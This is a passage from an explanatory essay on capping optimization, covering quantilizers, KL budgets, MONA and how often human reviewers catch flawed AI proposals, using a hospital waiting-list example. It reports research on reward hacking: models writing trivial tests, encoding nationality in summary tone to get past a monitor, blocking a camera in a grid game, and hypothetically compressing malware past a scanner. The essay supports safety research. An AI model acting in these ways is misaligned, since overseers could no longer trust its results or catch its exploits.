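Better proxy models allowed a harder search, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the generator larger, from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, barely changed the KL at which the true score peaked. This suggests that a fixed cap might keep working as the generator improves, though the experiments compared only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

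In these experiments, a KL penalty kept the KL small but didn't otherwise help. The true score depended only on the KL the generator had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. At a given KL, the penalized generator had a higher proxy score but no better true score, so its proxy score was more misleading. The researchers thought this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

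Their formula also implies that collecting fresh human feedback during training helps. If developers divide the same total distance into k equal stages and train a new proxy model before each one, the gain increases by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and it can hold only up to some number of stages.

Later work found a similar rise and fall with direct alignment methods, which train a generator on human comparisons without a separate proxy model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, when GPT-4's judgement of which answer is better is used in place of the true score. Correcting for the length of the answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Generators with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on length as a cue for quality.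 A tight budget may therefore favour simple shortcuts, as it did with the teacher that learned to say nothing.

The 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy models of three sizes, tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest true score each model achieved at any n. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, this formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line, but the data couldn't distinguish it from a plain logarithm. The pattern held when random errors changed a third of the labels.

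In the simplest version of their theory, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 11%. They used the judge's scores to find the best n for each proxy model, which a developer without access to true scores couldn't do.

### Finding the peak with a sample of true scores

Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to find the peak. They start from a theorem that, as long as the true value is bounded, the expected true value under best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson has at most one turning point as the search gets harder. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

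The theorem seems too strong as stated. Suppose the true value of a plan at score percentile u, from 0 to 1, is u − 1.2u^5 + 0.4u^50, which always lies between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, the expected true value rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.34 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 38, and climbs back to 0.19 by n = 1,000. The conclusion holds if the true value, plotted against the percentile, has at most one turning point. That is often plausible, but it is an assumption about a quantity nobody can observe directly.

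Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the n at which searching harder stops helping. Increasing n slightly shifts probability from outputs below the percentile e^(−1/n), which is the 94th at n = 16, to those above it. This stops helping when the outputs gaining probability have, on average, true scores no higher than those losing it. If that happens at more than one n, as in the example above, HedgeTune could settle on the bottom of the dip, so it would be sensible to also calculate the expected true value across the whole range of n.

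Khalaf and colleagues tested the method in an artificial setting and a more realistic one. In the artificial test, a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy score equalled the true score except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. Even when the two scores disagreed only in the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature had an expected true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n for n of about 50 or more.

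The realistic test used an existing model of human preferences to provide the true scores. The researchers trained much smaller proxy models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise, and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak when the true score rose and then fell as the search got stronger, but if the true score fell from the start, the best setting was the unmodified base model.

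Tuning for a harder search takes more true scores, because only the top of the ranking matters. A sample of 1,000 plans contains about 60 above the dividing line for n = 16, but only about one above the line for n = 1,000. The researchers suggest getting the true scores from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. This would help the hospital only if the judge gave low scores to plans that harm patients by striking them off. If it rated those plans highly, as a busy manager might, HedgeTune would recommend a harder search.

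The hospital would have to repeat the calibration only when the generator, the score or the task changed, so it could review these plans much more carefully than it reviews everyday ones. A panel could spend a day tracing what each of a few hundred plans would do to individual patients.

### Setting the cap without knowing the peak

Gillen proposes setting q according to how reliable the score is on ordinary plans. If k is the average gap between score and true value for plans from the base distribution, the bound on hidden costs also limits the average gap in the top fraction to k/q. The developer then picks the q that maximizes the top fraction's average score minus k/q.

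If scores and true values run from 0 to 1 and the scores are evenly spread, the best q is √(2k), where k is the average gap between score and true value. Halving q therefore requires a gap one quarter as large. A gap of 0.02 gives q = 0.2, a gap of 0.005 gives q = 0.1, and a gap of 0.00005 gives q = 0.01.

Showing that the scores are that accurate takes many checks, as does estimating the rate of harmful plans. Even if reviewers check N randomly chosen plans and find every score exactly right, the average gap could still be about 3/N. The smallest q they can justify is then √(6/N), which is 0.14 after 300 checks and 0.01 after 60,000.

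Gillen's full version replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible true values, and measures how well that distribution predicts the true values. The best rule then leaves out the highest-scoring plans if their estimates are too uncertain, so it is not always a quantilizer. He thinks a system could learn when to be uncertain more easily than it could learn human values, since it might only need to become less sure as situations differ more from its training data.

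He tried the idea only on toy examples, with an invented distribution and an invented bound on its errors. He also concedes that the cap limits what a system can do, which will tempt people to bypass it, and that a quantilizer might still build a maximizer to do its work.

Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can find the breaking point in advance, because it depends on how heavy-tailed the proxy's errors are. To know that, developers would have to specify mathematically what people want, and then they wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues consider it a plausible default that searching harder does harm in general-purpose systems, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out.

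This argument applies more to HedgeTune than to Gillen's rule. HedgeTune has to locate the peak, so it needs true scores for the rare plans near the top of the ranking. Gillen's bound holds for the worst possible errors with a given average and doesn't depend on where the peak is. It needs only an average over ordinary plans, which people can estimate by sampling. But both methods assume that someone can recognize a good plan after examining it closely, which is reasonable for a waiting list but much less so for a system that can affect almost anything.

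In the hospital example, the logarithmic budget recommended by Aouad and colleagues could allow far too much search. If the hospital has 2,000 comparisons and a tenth of the plans in them are relevant to its current problem, the rule taken literally allows ln(200), or 5.3 nats. This corresponds to best-of-n with n around 540. At that strength, 42% of the plans the generator offered would strike patients off.

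Maier and colleagues recommend stopping the optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity so that it can't be optimized beyond a certain point. The formulas found by Gao and colleagues suggest that a wide margin need not sacrifice much of the gain. In reinforcement learning, stopping at half the distance at which the gain peaks keeps 85% of the maximum gain, while going to twice that distance keeps only 61%.

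With best-of-n, using a quarter of the KL at which the true score peaks keeps three-quarters of the gain. If the true score peaked at 4 nats, the KL of choosing the best of about 150 plans, choosing the best of six would give nearly three-quarters of the improvement. In the hospital example, the chance of a plan that strikes patients off would also fall from 14% to 0.6%.

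## Limiting how long and how broad a plan may be

The caps described so far treat a plan as a single choice. Many plans take weeks or months, though, and a generator may propose them one step at a time. It then matters whether the cap applies to each step or to the whole plan.

### Capping each step or the whole plan

A quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes any single step at most twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the generator quantilizes each of ten steps separately, the factors multiply, so a particular ten-step plan can become 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. With q = 0.1, the factor can reach ten billion. A quantilizer that ranks complete ten-step plans and picks from the top half never makes a plan more than twice as likely.

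Suppose the hospital's planners could drop patients in three weekly steps. They first create an "inactive" category for patients who are hard to reach, then move everyone who hasn't answered a text message into it, and finally leave that category out of the reported average and stop booking the people in it. If 1 planner in 10 would take each step after the ones before it, 1 in 1,000 would complete the sequence. A generator that picks each week's step from the top-scoring 10% could complete it every time, provided each step scores well. One that picks from the top-scoring 10% of complete three-week plans would propose it at most 1 time in 100.

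The designer could compensate with a stricter per-step cap, but this soon leaves little room for selection. Keeping the total factor to 10 requires a q of about 0.79 at each step for a ten-step plan and about 0.98 for a 100-step plan, which is close to plain imitation.

Factors multiply in this way only for harms that depend on several steps together. If each week's step has its own hidden harm, and nothing done in one week affects the harm in another, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level in each week, and therefore also in total, however long the plan is.

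A simple calculation shows one reason for Taylor's warning, reported by MIRI, about repeated games. Suppose a plan has 100 steps whose scores are independent and normally distributed. Picking each step from the top 10% raises the average score per step by about 1.75 standard deviations. Picking the whole plan from the top 10% raises it by only about 0.18, because good and bad steps mostly cancel out over a long plan, so even the best human plans are not far above average. To match the step-by-step gain, the generator would have to choose from the best 1 in 10^68 plans, which would make the bound on hidden harm meaningless.

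For shorter plans, the whole-plan cap gives a tighter limit for the same average score. Over ten such steps, picking each step from the top half scores the same on average as picking whole plans from the top 1.5%. But the step-by-step version can make a plan up to 1,024 times as likely, compared with about 66 times for the whole-plan version. A designer who fears harms that build up over several steps should therefore cap the whole plan, while one who is confident that each step's harm is separate can cap the steps.

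### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed a version of quantilization for long sequences of decisions in which each action can affect what happens later. Her method, quantilal control, models the task as a Markov decision process with finitely many states. In each state, the agent picks an action, and known probabilities determine the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. Both add up over time, with later amounts counting for less.

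A reference policy, such as the behaviour of human planners, replaces the base distribution. As in Taylor's proof, in the worst case all the hidden penalty falls on the state whose share of the agent's time has risen by the largest factor relative to the reference policy. The agent therefore maximizes its average reward minus η times that factor, where the designer sets η. If η = 0.1, the agent lets the largest factor rise from 10 to 11 only if its average reward rises by more than 0.1.

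Suppose the hospital under human planners spends 0.1% of its time in a state where patients who need treatment are missing from the list. If the agent's share of time in any state is at most 10 times the human planners' share, the hospital spends at most 1% of its time in that state. This limit doesn't loosen as the plan gets longer, because it applies to the share of time in each state and not to the sequence of actions. Kosoy showed that if the reference policy doesn't change over time, the guaranteed value settles at a fixed level as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

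The agent can't sample the top fraction of states directly, because it can reach states only through its actions. It has to find a policy, often a randomized one, that gives the best trade-off the environment allows. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Quantilizing over many steps is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

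Quantilal control is hard to use in practice because it needs so many states. Its guarantee assumes that the penalty depends only on the current state. In the staged example, the harm in week three depends on what happened in weeks one and two, so the state has to record those steps. Recording just 30 yes-or-no facts about the hospital takes about a billion states, and the designer would also need accurate probabilities for moving between them. Quantilal control is best understood as showing what a sound cap for long plans would limit, rather than as a method a hospital could use.

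### Rewarding only the next step

Another approach is to limit how far ahead the training process looks. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that KL penalties and quantilizers share a weakness because a policy's distance from an imitator doesn't measure how dangerous the policy is or how hard it is for people to supervise. They add that developers can't easily tune a cap on that distance if they can't detect the harm. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), instead removes the reward a policy would get for setting up a later exploit.

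Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA trains the agent to maximize

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

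Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that gets a high total reward through at least two steps, all necessary and none sufficient alone. In the hospital, creating the "inactive" category does not change the average wait in week one. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit that step with the drop in week three, so the generator would learn to create the category for that purpose. Under MONA, the reward for the step depends only on how useful the overseer thinks it is in week one. If the overseer sees no use for the category, training gives the generator no incentive to propose it.

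The MONA paper uses a diagram of which variables affect the agent's reward to show what the agent has an incentive to control. This is anything that its action can affect and that can in turn affect its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later state and reward, while under MONA it includes only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

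Approval lets the agent learn long strategies, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer when the agent takes them. Without it, the agent would be short-sighted and often useless. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the expected future reward under a human expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward and can do better, unlike a perfect imitator of the expert.

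### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness and validity but not for how well they covered the problem. The training set had 649 problems. The researchers told the model to program badly to leave room for improvement in training.

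After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Later it submitted code that always returned the same value. In a comparison of ten training runs for each method, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

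The loan experiment tested for hidden communication between steps. The model summarized a made-up loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Accepting only applicants whose income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any allusion to nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points.

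The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively, for example by stressing their missing credit history. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in an application, its reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference to its reward. MONA can therefore lose up to 0.6 points of measured reward here, but those points came from discrimination that the designers didn't want.

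The monitor didn't teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still conveyed it through tone. They think earlier training had made the model reluctant to mention it.

The third setting is Camera Dropbox, a game on a grid of 16 squares. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from one step, which is MONA, to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, while agents that optimized many steps ahead learned to block the camera.

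Adding more random noise to the approval lengthened the horizon the agent needed to perform well, but even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, although it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons became safe. A designer can't use this to choose a horizon, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

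These results might have occurred because MONA steered the agents away from ever trying the exploit. To check this, the researchers began with a neural network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour and taught the intended one. They also tried a fourth setting, a series of auctions in which agents could gain by colluding. Agents trained by either method bid honestly, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helped.

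### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer judges steps by what they lead to. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The tone of the summaries again came to reflect nationality, because the untrained copy responded to that tone.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, ordered from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. In the second, which they think is usually the best choice, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. Using a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more strategies, but its forecast may be high without revealing that the reward comes from an exploit.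 Judging steps by simulated results removes most of the protection, and judging them by real results is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

At the hospital, the person who approves a step should therefore ask whether it makes sense as a way to treat patients sooner. If software that forecasts the reported average approves the steps instead, the generator will learn to create the "inactive" category after all.

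Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent researcher's follow-up that has not been through peer review, tested approval from a model that had learned to recognize good and bad steps. The approval score was the model's estimated probability of intended behaviour minus its estimated probability of cheating. Heath took the figures for ordinary training and for MONA with perfect approval from data that the DeepMind team had released, so they are not an independent replication:

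| Training method | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The best run with learned approval used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It failed at the task most of the time, which Heath attributes to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the game hasn't had much chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. No one has yet tested at full scale whether an imperfect overseer can preserve both safety and performance.

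### What MONA leaves open

MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider such exploits easier to detect and prevent, if the designer makes steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately.

This is a serious restriction for a plan generator. If the generator writes a complete three-week plan as a single step, MONA gives no protection against harms hidden in the plan, because it shortens the training horizon but not the plan itself. To get that protection, the hospital would have to train the generator on weekly proposals, with a separate approval for each one.

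A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example where an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also carry out the first half of an exploit for unrelated reasons, and then need to look only a little way ahead to finish it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues offer no proof that their training method, MONA, rules out any class of exploits.

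The drawback is that developers lose good plans that people wouldn't understand in advance. In 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A training process that relied on experts' approval would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, because these systems can do only limited harm and developers can usually notice and correct their exploits.

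When would a developer accept that loss? A developer who can see a long-range exploit can shorten the horizon once it appears, and one who can't see any has no evidence that a shorter horizon is needed. Farquhar and colleagues respond that waiting can destroy the evidence. They imagine an agent trained to make money that starts sending malicious software by email. If developers add a scanner for such software and train against it, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code, because doing so doesn't look useful to the overseer. The argument is strongest for harms that would be intolerable even if rare. For a waiting list, most developers would reasonably try monitoring first.

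### Limiting what a plan may involve

Designers can also limit a plan's scope. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers could build advanced AI as many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, instead of as a single agent with open-ended goals. Yudkowsky's task-directed AI is a single system that follows a series of orders from people, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. "Run 40 extra knee clinics by the end of March" is such an order, but "keep lowering the average wait" is not, because it has no end point.

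Limits on time and money work best against plans that gather resources. A hospital plan with a budget of £50,000 and a March deadline can't include buying up private clinics or building a large data centre. But striking patients off the waiting list takes an afternoon and costs almost nothing, so no such limit would rule it out. A tight budget could even make matters worse by excluding the honest plans, which need staff and rooms.

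A deadline can also hide harm if the scoring stops there. Some of the patients who were struck off may return as emergencies six months later. A score that covers only the next twelve weeks misses them, but an overseer who thinks about what happens afterwards might foresee them.

Limits on permitted actions target the harm more directly, and designers can impose them either by telling the generator what not to do or by making the forbidden action impossible. Suppose the hospital instructs its generator not to change patient records, and 1 in 100 of its drafts breaks this rule. If the generator writes 100 drafts and offers the one with the best score, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft breaks the rule. If such drafts score highest, the generator offers one 63% of the time. The instruction changes the base distribution, but selection can undo much of that change. If the generator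 instead fills in a form that has fields only for staff rotas and clinic hours, selection cannot produce a plan that edits records.

Farquhar and colleagues describe limits of this second kind in systems that act. Designers of a system that manages a data centre's workload can define a safe range of settings and let the system operate freely within it. Designers of an agent that uses a computer can make it unable to delete files permanently. Farquhar and colleagues consider such limits sensible where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach the same result. In open-ended environments there are usually many ways, so a safe range is hard to construct.

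When a generator only makes proposals, the limit has to apply to what a plan can contain, or to what the people who carry it out may do without further permission. Taking away the generator's tools isn't enough, because those people have tools of their own. A generator with no access to the waiting list can still recommend that a clerk remove 400 names from it.

Restricting plans to a narrow form still leaves some harmful ones available. By changing clinic hours alone, the hospital could close the clinic that treats the most complicated cases. Family doctors would stop referring such patients, and the average wait would fall. Similarly, the loan experiment limited access instead of relying on an instruction, so the model that made the decision couldn't see the original application. The forbidden information still reached it through the tone of a summary it was allowed to read.

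### When short steps add up

One objection to limiting horizon and scope is that many short, narrow steps can add up to a long, broad plan that nobody has examined. In the staged removal of patients, for example, the manager sees a new category, then a tidying of records, then a change to a report, and each is a step that 1 planner in 10 would take.

Accurate checks on each step can still miss the risk that a whole plan exceeds its limit. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), a paper about choosing courses of medical treatment, proves this for budgets. Suppose two strategies each have two stages, and every stage costs either 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first strategy, both stages always cost the same, so the total is 2 half the time. In the second, the costs are independent, so the total is 2 only a quarter of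 the time. With a budget of 1, the first strategy overspends twice as often, although the probabilities of each cost at each stage are the same in both. A stage-by-stage rule therefore has to keep track of the total spent so far.

Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of the objection. The path to a harmful outcome might look best to the overseer at every step. An agent may also have goals that its training didn't reward, and use a single step to commit itself to a later course. They reply that finding a harmful long-range plan by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, because plans that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

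How far this reply holds depends on what the overseer likes. If the three steps don't affect approval, the hospital's generator completes the sequence about as often as human planners do, 1 time in 1,000. If the overseer prefers tidy records and the generator picks each step from the top 10% by approval, it could complete the sequence every time, even though it never looks beyond the current week. MONA stops the generator from searching for the sequence, but the effect of selecting for approval still compounds from step to step.

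Two safeguards would work better against this than checking each step more carefully. The generator could write the whole sequence in advance, so that the manager reads all three changes together and has to approve any departure from them as a new plan. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a sequence of steps with many branches is harder to judge than a single step of the same length, which is a reason to prefer one fixed plan. But a fixed plan also makes the generator slower to respond when staff fall ill or demand rises. Alternatively, the manager could compare the current waiting list with the original every few weeks and ask what happened to each person who left it without treatment. That review would reveal the harm whichever steps had led to it, but only after it had begun.

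The designer can also turn the whole-plan cap into a running total, as Cohen and colleagues did with their KL budget for whole conversations. After each step, the generator divides the probability it gave that step by the step's base probability, then multiplies the running total by the result. It may not take a step that would push the total above, say, 10. If it makes the "inactive" category ten times as likely in week one, it has reached the limit and can't raise the probability of either later step. The chance of completing the sequence is then 1 in 100, the same as for a quantilizer that picks whole plans with q = 0.1.

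The running total has to cover everything that could combine into one harm. If the hospital starts a new total every quarter, or keeps separate totals for the generators that handle records, letters and reports, the factors multiply again. Four quarterly allowances of a factor of 10 let the probability of the harmful sequence rise 10,000-fold over a year, which is enough to make it certain.

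## Whether the cap removes hidden dangers or only makes them rarer once a person chooses

Even a cap that covers a whole year of proposals limits only what the generator offers. A hospital carries out the plan its manager picks, so the harm to patients also depends on how many proposals she sees and how often she spots a bad one.

### Dangers that are absent, rare or common in human plans

People would never write some harmful plans, such as a clinic timetable that happens to trigger an undiscovered fault in the reporting software. A trusted base gives such a plan zero probability, so a quantilizer using that base never proposes it at any value of q. But a learned imitator may give a little probability to things people never do, and no sample of human plans can show that a probability is exactly zero.

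Other harmful plans appear occasionally, like the 1 in 1,000 that removes patients from the waiting list. The cap leaves these in but limits them to at most 1 in 100 plans at q = 0.1. This does not bound the expected loss if hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited.

The cap gives the least protection against harms that are common in human plans. Suppose 3 in 10 planners free up clinic time by dropping follow-up appointments, and each such plan leaves one patient with a complication that nobody catches. The freed slots go to new patients, so these plans score better than plans that keep the follow-ups, though not as well as the ten that strike patients off. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses from the top 1,000 of 10,000 plans, of which ten strike patients off and 990 drop follow-ups. The bound allows any type of plan to become up to ten times as common as it is among human plans. Ten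 times 30% is 300%, so the bound does not limit the share of plans that drop follow-ups.

In this example the common harm does more damage than the rare one. Averaged over all proposals, plans that drop follow-ups harm about one patient per proposal, while plans that strike patients off harm 0.4 because they are much rarer. The manager may have approved dropped follow-ups for years and see nothing wrong with them. But a common harm leaves traces in the hospital's records, so staff can find missed complications there and add them to the score, which would do more good than a stricter cap.

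### What the person's choice adds

Suppose the generator shows the manager k proposals from the same quantilizer, and she takes one. If a kind of plan has probability b among human planners, each proposal is of that kind with probability at most b/q. The chance that at least one of the k proposals is of that kind is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most kb/q. She can take only a plan she has seen, so the plan she takes is of that kind with probability at most kb/q, or k/q times the human probability.

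In the hospital example with q = 0.01, each proposal strikes patients off with probability 0.1. If the proposals are independent, all five are harmless with probability 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so at least one is harmful with probability 0.41. The k/q ceiling is a little higher, at 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, because it adds the five probabilities and so counts cases with several harmful plans more than once.

How often a harmful plan reaches patients depends on how the manager chooses among the five proposals. If she picks at random, she takes a harmful plan 10% of the time, the same as if she had seen only one proposal. If she always takes the plan with the shortest forecast wait, she takes a harmful one 41% of the time, as often as a quantilizer with q = 0.0024 would offer one. Choosing this way in effect continues the generator's search, and can add as much as 2.3 bits of optimization strength to the generator's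 6.6.

Now suppose she reviews the proposals and rejects each harmful one with probability 0.8. To be cautious, suppose also that she picks any harmful plan she fails to reject, since it has the shortest forecast wait. Each proposal has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 probability of being harmful and getting past her, so the probability that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. This is almost the same as the 10% risk from a single unreviewed proposal, so her review only just makes up for showing her five proposals instead of one. If she reviewed a single proposal, the risk would be 2%.

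With q = 0.1, each proposal has a 1% chance of being harmful. A set of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one harmful plan, and review lowers the chance that the person choosing picks one to 1.0%.

The risk of adopting a harmful plan grows with the number of decisions. If the hospital makes 50 such choices, the chance that it adopts at least one harmful plan is 99.4% with q = 0.01 and 39% with q = 0.1. On average, it would adopt 4.8 harmful plans in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

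The k/q ceiling holds regardless of how the proposals are related, but the other figures assume that the proposals are independent and that the manager has a separate 80% chance of catching each harmful one. The second assumption is doubtful, because all ten harmful plans do the same thing. A manager who understands what a "routine clean-up of records" can hide will probably catch them all, and one who doesn't will miss them all.

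Suppose 4 managers in 5 always catch plans with hidden dangers and the fifth never does, instead of every manager catching 80% of them. With q = 0.1, the chance that a hospital adopts at least one such plan in 50 decisions falls from 39% to 18%. The harm is concentrated in fewer hospitals but is much worse in each, because those with an unsuspecting manager adopt about 2.5 such plans on average. With q = 0.01, they adopt about 20.

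### How often people notice a flawed proposal

Most measured detection rates are below 80%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six small tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

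Results varied widely around the average. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. A hospital that knew only its manager's average rate would not know how well she would handle a particular kind of harm.

Doctors did better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues. The 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. A person reviewing an AI's plan would probably do worse, because these physicians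 had worked out their own answers first.

How often physicians resisted the system's wrong answers depended heavily on the sources. They resisted in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it matters for embedded risks because a plan that strikes patients off comes with a plausible reason for doing so.

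Other studies also found that people often follow wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI label for a tutoring decision was wrong, 66% of tutors' decisions and 75.5% of online crowd workers' decisions were wrong too. A control group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer such errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted wrong suggestions 61% of the time. When they rejected one, they got the answer right only 29% of the time, so rejecting a bad proposal doesn't mean a person will find a good one.

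*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice in about 7% of all 560 assessments. This figure can't replace the miss rate in the hospital calculation, because many of those assessments involved no wrong advice. Experts changed sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse.

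Putting the measured rates, before rounding, into the hospital calculation, again with five proposals, gives these chances of adopting a plan that strikes patients off:

| Share of harmful plans the manager catches | q = 0.01, one decision | q = 0.1, one decision | q = 0.1, at least once in 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed) | 9.6% | 1.0% | 39% |
| 65% (physicians, all cases) | 16% | 1.8% | 59% |
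| 39% (programmers) | 27% | 3.0% | 78% |
| 35% (physicians, when a source seemed to support the error) | 29% | 3.2% | 81% |
| 0% (no review) | 41% | 4.9% | 92% |

The risk per decision varies by a factor of about three across these rates, and by a factor of nine or ten between the two values of q. A cap therefore reduces the risk more than any improvement in review that a hospital could expect based on these studies. The rates are only approximate here, because they come from studies of code, quiz questions and medical images, not of how well people judge hospital plans.

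### Rejecting good plans as well as bad ones

The calculation also assumes that the manager never rejects an honest plan. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. They overrode 44% of wrong advice and 32% of correct advice with one interface, and 35% and 23% with another. The interface changed how often people accepted advice but not how well they told correct advice from wrong.

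If the hospital's manager were like these participants and saw one proposal at a time with q = 0.01, 10% of the plans she saw and about 8.5% of the plans she accepted would be harmful. Most of her apparent vigilance would be a general reluctance to accept proposals.

Medical physicists who check radiotherapy plans have a job close to that of the hospital manager. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) generated 20 prostate cancer plans with automatic planning software. For five of the plans, they entered wrong data of the kind a user might enter by mistake. Some had the wrong prescribed dose, and some had too narrow a safety margin around the tissue to be treated. Five physicists then reviewed all the plans.

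Four of the five physicists found the wrong dose in the first ten plans, and three did in the second ten. The abstract gives an overall detection rate of 80%, but based on these counts it appears to be 70% or less. Two physicists never checked the margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught every margin error but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of correct plans. With q = 0.01, if the hospital's manager caught every harmful plan but passed only 13% of honest ones, she would reject all five proposals more than half the time.

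The margin errors were hidden dangers because each faulty plan met its dose targets when measured against its own treatment area, which was too narrow. When measured against the correct area, the typical dose reaching nearly all of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57. In the second ten plans, the label on the treatment area stated whether the margin was standard. This did not help, and Court and colleagues suggest that the reviewers didn't expect to find that information there. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them after learning that they were an issue. The study is small, with reviewers from a single institution, but it suggests that a manager who knows which harm to look for is much more likely to catch it than one who reads each plan for general soundness.

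### When harmful plans are rare, people look less hard

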